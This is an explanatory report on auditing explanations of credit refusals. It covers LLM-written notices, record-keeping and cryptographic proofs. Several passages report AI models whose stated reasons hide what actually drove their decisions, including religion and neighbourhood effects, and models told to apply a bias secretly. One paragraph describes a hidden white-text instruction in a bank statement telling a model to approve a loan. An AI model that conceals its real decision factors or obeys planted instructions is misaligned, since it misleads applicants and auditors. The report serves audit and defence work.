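*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how well 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. A program could compute every reason for each refusal exactly. In one case, a family had assets above the limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone was enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, mentioned only the assets. This reason was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would still be refused because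 of the home.

Arunkumar therefore tests whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. When several reasons would each be enough for a refusal, an explanation passes only if it cites at least one fact from each reason. The lender's earlier penalty for high utilisation or high card debt poses the same problem.

Five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed on 92% to 99% of refusals with multiple reasons, while small open models passed on 23% to 70%. On refusals with four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged only 84%. These pass rates are generous, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation does not suggest that change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, the changes they proposed worked in only 8% to 56% of cases.

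In most of these tests the prompt contained the rules. Without them, the score of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. An ensemble of decision trees has no short list of rules to put in a prompt, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to outside explanations of a credit model. The remedy is to compute the reasons first, so that the language model only has to put them into words, which is also much easier to check. When Arunkumar gave three small models the full list of reasons, they passed 95% of the time on average.

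### When a language model explains its own decision

Nobody has a correct list of reasons to check a self-explanation against, so researchers test whether the explanation fits the model's behaviour. They have used two main approaches, and some results are more favourable than others.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and income. Other language models then predicted each model's answer to a real case that differed in one or two features, first without its explanation and then with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictors' accuracy without and with the explanation, the score is

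$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how the models decide. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, including 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

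Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. The researchers interpret this gap, which is small but consistent across model families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Still, another capable model could supply most of the information that made the explanations useful without any access to how the first model made its decision.

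The less favourable evidence comes from searching for influences that models leave out of their reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from 2025 pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one factor, such as a sentence about religion. If approval rates differed significantly, the factor had influenced the decisions. They then read the model's reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed, and counted the influence as undisclosed if no more than 30% of the reasoning cited it.

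| Model | Undisclosed influence on loan approval | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority religion | +3.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Proficient English | +4.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | +2.8 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the relevant responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other. A notice based on the first response would have given debt as the reason. That would be hard to defend under Regulation B, because the same debt did not prevent approval when the sentence about religion changed.

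When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, the method detected it in 85% of 40 tests. The language model that writes the altered applications can change more than it should, so a validator needs to read a sample of the pairs.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) directly examined the reasons models gave for their decisions. They presented four small open models with 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Each application appeared twice, once with data for its actual neighbourhood, where minority groups were concentrated, and once with data for a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same city. The models decided each case and chose from the nine standard denial codes.

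Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral 7B, showed almost no difference in its decisions, so comparing approval rates alone would not have revealed a problem. But when it denied both versions, it gave significantly more reasons for denying the minority version in 12 of 15 comparisons. None of the nine codes mentions a neighbourhood's racial make-up, so applicants could not tell from the extra reasons what had produced them. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help, and it widened the gap in the use of "Other", the code that is hardest to contest.

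In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models whether each input raises, lowers or does not affect their predictions of events such as bankruptcy and loan repayment, then compared the answers with SHAP values computed for the same models. Average agreement ranged from 29% to 57% across the models, while guessing would be right a third of the time. The results are rough because the questions were about inputs in general, not particular applicants, and the loan data had only 12 numerical inputs.

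The method is still useful because it shows that a lender can compute attributions for a language model as it would for any other model. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 queries per case for 21 inputs. A lender that uses a language model to make decisions would do better to base its notices on these attributions than on the model's own explanations.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. One innocent reason could be that a model can recognise a familiar condition from several symptoms, so removing the symptom it cited does not change the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also altered medical questions for three commercial models, and it compared clinicians' ratings of the responses with lay people's trust in them.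 The comparison matters because patients often trust such text without being able to check it. Comparable tests on insurance decisions are hard to find.

Some researchers doubt that any of these tests is adequate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection and that existing measures of faithfulness do not suit them. But a lender has to show that the factors in its notices changed its decisions, and it can test that directly with paired applications without settling whether the model introspects. On the evidence so far, lenders can use a self-explanation to choose which factors to test but should not put it in a notice untested.

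### The semantic robustness index

Baviskar, whose attack on a credit model also disturbed its SHAP values, proposes the Semantic Robustness Index to measure how much written explanations change. A language model writes one rationale for the original application and another for the altered one. The index combines scores for the rationales' plausibility, stability and internal consistency into a number from 0 to 1. According to the paper, the index fell under both attacks, often before the credit model's accuracy dropped much, so it might serve as an early warning.

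The paper gives no formula for the index, no weights for its three parts and no values, so nobody can reproduce it or judge how large the fall was. Baviskar acknowledges that the index depends on a language model with its own biases and weaknesses.

Even with those details, the index could fall because the credit model relied on different factors, the writing model phrased the same reasons differently, or the scoring model was inconsistent. Suppose rationales for an unchanged application score 0.90 when the lender runs the process twice, and rationales for an attacked application score 0.87. Only the 0.03 difference could then come from the attack, and some of it may be justified because the credit scores changed too. Like other stability scores, the index would also give a high score to an explanation that never changes.

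Arunkumar's study suggests that how well a language model judges explanations depends on both the question and the model. Three models rated explanations for which the right verdict was already known. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two marks, and their ratings barely separated explanations that would help the applicant from those that would not. When asked whether acting on the explanation would lead to approval, GPT-6 Luna separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, but Qwen 3.8 27B had an AUC of only 0.67.

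A language model's score therefore means little until the lender has tested that model, using the same question, on explanations known to be right or wrong. For notices, it is still simpler to measure the share whose stated reasons change.

### Changes in wording, model version and documents

Before measuring any of these effects, a validator should rerun the same prompt several times. A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when its temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero. In four such runs by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, GPT-4o's rank accuracy ranged from 90% to 97.5%.

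The wording of the lender's instructions can matter much more. In the same study, a short prompt without detailed rules lowered the accuracy of directions by 6 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. In Arunkumar's tests, adding one sentence that asked for every applicable rule raised the pass rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 points, but raised the pass rate of the leading commercial models by at most 5 points. A lender should treat its prompt as part of the model and validate it again after any edit.

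Applicants' wording can also change an AI system's decision. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 complaints to the CFPB, each in 36 styles typical of people of different ages, education and income, without changing the facts. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Average differences between groups were no more than half a percentage point, so an audit that compared only those averages would have missed the instability.

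Priest also changed relevant facts, for example by adding a documented bank error, and the systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly than to changes in style. Validators should copy this control to rule out a system that ignores the text. They should also check that the rewrites preserve the facts. Two language models compared the rewrites with the originals and reported important changes of fact in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, though the instability persisted in rewrites that neither had flagged. Converting every complaint to one plain style before the decision nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's differences by education and income, but it did not make individual decisions more stable.

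Priest measured decisions rather than explanations, but a lender can run the same experiment on the reasons in its notices. The experiment should also test prompt injection, which is text written to influence the model. An applicant could, for example, add a line in white type to a bank statement that instructs the model to approve the loan. A lender that uses a language model only for translation can avoid the problem by keeping applicants' documents out of the prompt.

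Changing the model can undo this work. If the lender in the earlier example replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-4o-mini to save money, the share of correct directions could fall from 98% to about 60%, even though the prose remained as fluent. Settings also matter. Switching on extended reasoning raised the pass rates of four open models in Arunkumar's study from 40–77% to 89–99%. The lender should specify the exact version and settings in its contract with the supplier, and repeat all the tests before accepting a change to either.

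| What the validator changes | What should happen to the reasons |
|---|---|
| Nothing: rerun the same prompt | No change; any change is the baseline for the other tests |
| Wording of the instructions, or order of the inputs | No change |
| Names of the inputs, replaced by neutral codes | No change |
| Model version or settings | No change in translation; in self-explanation, reasons may change but must still match behaviour |
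| Style of the applicant's letter | No change |
| An irrelevant sentence or hidden instruction in a document | No change |
| A relevant fact, or the sign of one attribution | The reasons change to match |

The test set should include the kinds of cases language models most often get wrong, such as those with favourable factors that sound unfavourable and refusals with four or more independent reasons. It also has to be large, because even if 1,000 test notices contain no errors, the lender can be 95% confident only that the error rate on similar cases is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to 300 false notices for every 100,000 refusals.

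## Keeping records that let an outsider audit an explanation

A refused applicant may dispute the explanation in her notice years after the lender sent it. By then the lender may have replaced the model, and the staff who configured the explanation software may have left. To settle the dispute, an auditor has to regenerate the explanation and compare it with the notice, which is possible only if the lender stored everything used to calculate the original.

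### What to store for each notice

The hypothetical lender's applicant earned $30,000, used 90% of her credit limit and scored 20. Her income put her score 20 points below the typical customer's, and her credit utilisation lowered it by another 30. The table shows how an audit of her notice could fail.

| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them, including computed ratios and filled gaps | A later credit file shows utilisation of 60%, and the auditor gets a loss of 15 points for each input |
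| The model file and the code that prepares its inputs | The auditor can run only the current model, so retraining could explain any difference |
| Explanation method, software version and settings | LIME gives −20 and −30 with a wide neighbourhood but −30 and −40 with a narrow one |
| The reference records themselves | "An approved customer" could be one with the same income, which removes income from the reasons |
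| Random seed and number of draws | The auditor cannot tell a chance difference from an altered explanation |
| The notice as sent, and who or what made the decision | The auditor has nothing to compare the new explanation with |

If any one item is missing, the lender has an innocent explanation for a mismatch, and the auditor can no longer show that the notice was false. Thousands of notices share the same model, settings and reference data, so the lender can save space by storing one copy of each version and recording which versions each notice used.

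Partial records can look complete. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced language-model training, comes with a package of code, settings, logs and verdicts that outsiders can use to inspect the recorded decisions and recompute the reported summaries. But rerunning some of the audits would also require arrays of numbers that the package omits, the matching versions of the model and data, and compatible hardware and software.

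Auditing a counterfactual explanation requires further records, such as the distance measure and which inputs the search could change. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) includes feature-selection data among the records for checking counterfactuals.

If a language model wrote the notice, the lender has to store the text itself, because it may not be able to generate the same text again. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, notes that suppliers update commercially hosted models without announcing it, so even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same output. At best, an auditor can send the stored prompt to the same model, if it still exists, and see how much the new answer differs from the old one.

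US law requires much less than the table lists. Under Regulation B, as published by the CFPB, a creditor must keep the application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons. For consumer credit, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook, the creditor must keep them for 25 months after the notice, and longer during an investigation. The regulation's list does not name the model, the explanation settings or the reference data. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a creditor that enters application data into a computer system also need not store the complete written application. If an employee typed $30,000 instead of $50,000, the stored record might contain only the wrong figure.

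Applicants can sue under ECOA for up to five years after a violation, so a lender that deletes its records after 25 months may be unable to defend its notices. Five years is a more sensible minimum for the items in the table, although European lenders must justify keeping personal data for that long.

### Protecting the records from later changes

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the records since the decision. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, helps because changing even one character of the file produces a different code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes the reference data recorded in March, an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find that the March entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry.

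A lender that controls the whole log could still alter the March entry and recompute every later hash. It could also delete the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. To guard against both, the lender can send the latest hash to an outside party every day. The outsider learns nothing about applicants from the hash, but any later version of the log must be consistent with it.

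None of this guarantees that a record is true when the lender first writes it. Kadaboina acknowledges the same limit in the proposed protocol, which makes later changes to a source visible but does not prevent somebody from fabricating a source they control.

### What each level of access can establish

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
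| Decisions and explanations | Whether similar cases have compatible explanations | Whether the model used the stated reasons |
| Queries to the model as well | Whether changing a stated factor changes the score | Whether this model made the decisions |
| Reference data and past decisions as well | Whether past notices match the stated method and the real decisions | Whether the model treats some untested cases differently |
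| The full model as well | How the model computes any score | Why the lender built it that way |

With explanations alone, an applicant can check little beyond her own data. A group of applicants can pool their notices to check whether the explanations agree with nearby decisions, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that this may require an impossible number of cases. They also stress that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for trust, since explanations that pass can still mislead in other ways.

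Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model. The training data, training procedure and model design cannot replace this access, because the same data and design can produce models that behave differently. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its internal numbers to crash-testing the car and inspecting every component.

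The auditor should ask for scores, not only decisions. The hypothetical lender approves applicants who score at least 55 points. Changing the applicant's income to the typical customer's raises her score from 20 to 50, but the lender still refuses her. An auditor who saw only the decisions would miss that increase and conclude that changing income alone had no effect.

Access to a model's raw scores also reduces the number of cases an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested audits that compare approval rates between groups and stop once the evidence is sufficient. For one model of US census data, the average audit needed 2,349 cases with decisions alone and 708 with raw scores.

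A provider can answer an auditor's queries with a different model from the one it normally uses, so Cen and Alur are too optimistic when they also write that the results of query audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. Cen later helped test a related form of cheating in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* In those tests, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, chosen to have the opposite decision and similar confidence. A detector given only the query and the reported decision did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Access to raw scores raised its AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to the network's internal layers added about 0.11 more.

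In the same study, extra access hardly helped estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups. It reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while larger samples usually reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. An auditor should therefore choose what to request based on the question they need to answer. The exact figures may not apply to lenders, because the models were tiny neural networks with five inputs. If a lender uses an ensemble of decision trees, there are also no internal layers to inspect.

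Comparing the model's outputs with past decisions is an easier way to guard against substitution. A useful audit of adverse action notices probably requires at least access to the model's scores, the reference data and past decisions. Without the reference data, the auditor can test whether a stated factor matters but cannot reproduce the ranking used to select it for the notice.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for also giving auditors access to the system's internal workings and to contextual information about it. An auditor with a copy of the full model can run it without the lender seeing the test cases, and can look for code that handles unusual cases differently. Internal documents can show intent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI developers, lists approval emails, request tickets and decision logs among the material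 an auditor may need. At a lender, such documents could show that someone changed the reference group after complaints about a particular reason, which querying the model would not reveal.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Lenders often deny outsiders access to their models to protect trade secrets. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let an applicant check an explanation without seeing the model. It is partly a response to the argument by Bordt and colleagues that explanations fail when the parties have opposing interests.

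The lender first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which keeps the weights secret but prevents the lender from replacing them later. When an applicant asks for an explanation, the lender returns a prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify that the lender ran the agreed calculation on the committed weights, without revealing anything else about them.

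Because LIME draws its altered copies at random, a lender could rerun it until it produced an explanation the lender liked. ExpProof prevents this by having the lender commit to one random number in advance and the applicant supply another. The sum of the two determines the altered copies, so neither side can choose them alone.

The proof also checks LIME's regression without repeating all of it. The lender supplies the finished coefficients and a second set of numbers that limits how much better any other coefficients could be. Checking that limit takes less computation than solving the regression again.

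Yadav and colleagues measured the overhead on small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, using 300 altered copies per explanation. BorderLIME, their variant of LIME, explains the model at a nearby point where the decision changes.

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

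Other versions of ordinary LIME took up to about 1.5 minutes. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 refusals would occupy one of the researchers' 64-processor servers for about 81 days. This is practical, but the researchers tested random forests with only five or six trees, whereas a lender's ensemble may have hundreds. The method also requires rounding the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. If the lender makes decisions with the unrounded model, the proof applies to a slightly different model.

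A valid proof can accompany a misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues point out that a lender could train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations and then commit to it. Models like those Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME could also pass the proof check, because the lender would have run LIME on the committed model. The proof also does not show that the applicant's data were correct, that the settings were sensible, or that the explanation was faithful or stable.

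*ZKBoost* (2026) addresses an earlier step, training. It lets a lender prove that it trained a committed XGBoost model on a committed dataset with the stated algorithm. This would expose a model that somebody altered by hand after training, but the dataset could still be biased or false.

Most lenders could begin with a simpler approach, giving an outside party a hash of the new files each time they change the model, the settings or the reference data. An auditor bound by confidentiality can later open the files, check them against the hashes and rerun any explanation method, including SHAP. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the two sides cannot agree on an auditor to trust with the model.

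### Setting a limit on changed reasons

Suppose an auditor reruns the explanations for 1,000 randomly chosen refusals with new random draws, keeping the model and reference data fixed. In 30 cases, at least one principal reason changes. The observed rate $\hat p$ is 3%, but another sample of 1,000 would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

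$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $n = 1{,}000$ and $z = 1.96$. The result is about 2.1% to 4.3%. For a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year, this means that between 2,100 and 4,300 of them would have a different set of reasons on a rerun.

If the lender had set a limit of 5% in advance, it would pass, because the whole interval lies below the limit. It would fail with a limit of 2%. A limit of 3.5% falls inside the interval, so the result would be inconclusive. If the observed rate stayed at 3%, the auditor would need more than 5,000 cases to bring the top of the interval below 3.5%.

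When the result is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption, and whoever disputes it must supply the evidence. The lender passes for now if the auditor must prove that the rate exceeds 3.5%, but has not yet passed if it must itself prove that the rate is below 3.5%. The lender and auditor should agree on the burden of proof and the sample size before the test. An auditor who keeps adding cases until the result looks favourable will pass too many bad explanations, unless the test accounts for repeated checks.

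The lender can evaluate most of the cases in a large sample. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies audits in which the model's owner reports results and the auditor checks some of them. If $g$ is the gap between a result the auditor should accept and one it should reject, the sample has to grow in proportion to $1/g^2$, but the number of cases the auditor evaluates grows only in proportion to $1/g$. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the sample but only doubles the number of cases the auditor evaluates.

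In this example, the auditor would draw 5,000 refusals, the lender would report whether the reasons for each one changed, and the auditor would repeat a random selection of the reruns. As with falsified notices, if the lender misreported 1% of cases, 300 checks would probably be enough to expose it. The lender would have to record the random seeds, because without them even honestly reported results might not match the auditor's reruns. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the owner trains the model before anyone draws the audit sample and does not change it during the audit.

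Whether the limit should be 2% or 5% depends on how much harm a changed reason does, so statistics alone cannot determine it. If the fourth and fifth factors are nearly tied, naming one instead of the other may do the applicant little harm. But if a notice omits a missed payment that the credit bureau recorded by mistake, the applicant may lose the chance to correct the record and be refused elsewhere. A lender could therefore allow 5% of notices to change in any reason but only 1% to change in the leading reason. It should record why it considers those limits acceptable, so that a supervisor or court can dispute that judgement as well as the arithmetic.

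### Results by group and by closeness to the cut-off

Even when the overall rate is 3%, explanations can be much less reliable for some people. The table divides the same invented sample in two ways, and the changes in each division add up to 30.

| Refusals | Sampled | Reasons changed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 900 | 18 | 2% | 1.3–3.1% |
| Minority group | 100 | 12 | 12% | 7.0–19.8% |
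| Within 5 points of approval | 200 | 22 | 11% | 7.4–16.1% |
| Further from approval | 800 | 8 | 1% | 0.5–2.0% |

The lender would meet a 5% limit overall but exceed it for minority applicants and for those who were nearly approved. One likely cause of the second failure is that applicants just below the cut-off differ only slightly from those just above it. The contributions that make up this small gap are often small too, so a little random variation can reverse their order. These applicants are also the most likely to qualify soon if they know what to change.

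The two failures may have a single cause, though that would not reduce the harm to the people affected. If more minority applicants fall just short of approval, their notices will change more often even if the method works equally well for both groups. The auditor should compare applicants from each group at a similar distance from the cut-off before concluding that the method itself treats the groups differently.

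The interval for the minority group is wide because the sample has only 100 of its members. An auditor can instead sample 500 people from each group, then weight the results by the groups' true shares to estimate the overall rate. With many groups, some will exceed the limit by chance, so the auditor should check any surprising result on new cases.

### What a single trust score can hide

A report with a dozen rates is harder to read than one with a single number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, proposed a Trust Score that averages robustness $R$ and fidelity $F$:

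$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}F.$$

Robustness is high if an explanation changes little when the researchers add noise to the input. To measure fidelity, they replace the $k$ inputs that the explanation ranks highest with average values, giving an altered case $x_{\setminus k}$, and calculate

$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}.$$

They average this over several values of $k$, from 3 to 82. Their data were 253 records on malnutrition in Madagascar, each with 83 inputs, and they audited explanations for 30 test cases.

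| Model and method | Robustness | Change in prediction without the top three inputs | Fidelity | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 1.6% | 0.885 | 0.812 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 38% | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 16% | 0.764 | 0.729 |

The first two rows have almost the same Trust Score but very different components, and their order depends on the weights. If robustness counts for 70% of the total, XGBoost with SHAP leads 0.87 to 0.78. If fidelity counts for 70%, the neural network with LIME leads 0.84 to 0.73. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that the score loses nuance and that choosing the weights requires judgement.

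The fidelity formula has a more serious fault. As printed, it gives a value near 1 when removing the top inputs barely changes the prediction, but Ralinirina and colleagues interpret such a value as evidence of a noticeable change. For the neural network, removing SHAP's top three inputs moved the prediction ten times as far as removing LIME's, yet LIME received the higher fidelity and Trust Score. If fidelity is redefined as the size of the change, SHAP leads by 0.47 to 0.43.

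The robustness component can also give a perfect score to an empty explanation. For some cases, SHAP assigned zero to all 83 inputs of the XGBoost model. The researchers added a tiny constant to make the calculation possible, which turns such an explanation into an equal split among the inputs. If the values are still zero after noise is added, the two explanations are identical and robustness is 1.

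Averaging robustness and fidelity would still be a problem if the formula were corrected. An explanation with robustness of 1 and fidelity of 0.5 would score 0.75, the same as one with 0.75 on both, although the first may be consistently wrong. A lender should require an explanation to meet a separate minimum for each property. If managers want a single result, the report can state how many requirements failed and name them.

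### Responding to a failed test

When the reasons change, the lender should start with the smallest fix that would remove the cause. If the method draws too few altered copies, the lender can draw more. If two factors are nearly tied, it can name both.

When the method fails only in certain cases, the lender can stop using it for those cases. In the example, it could send applicants within five points of approval to loan officers and keep automated explanations for the rest, where only 1% of notices changed. Officers would then review about 20,000 of 100,000 refusals by hand each year, and the notices for those refusals would have to reflect what the officers considered.

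The lender needs to replace an explanation method that fails across the portfolio, though it may still use the method internally to look for faults in the model. If no method gives accurate and reproducible reasons, the problem is probably the model. The lender can then constrain the model or replace it with an interpretable one, even if this reduces accuracy. If the lender finds that its explanations came from a substitute model, it should immediately stop sending them.

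Repairing the method only corrects future notices. To correct past ones, the lender can use the stored records to regenerate the explanations, find the applicants whose stated reasons were false and send them new notices. This matters most for people who may still be able to dispute an error in their credit file.

The lender then has to test the repair on new cases. If it tries ten useless repairs and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. The log should include every failed attempt as well as the final pass, so an outsider can see how many repairs the lender tried.
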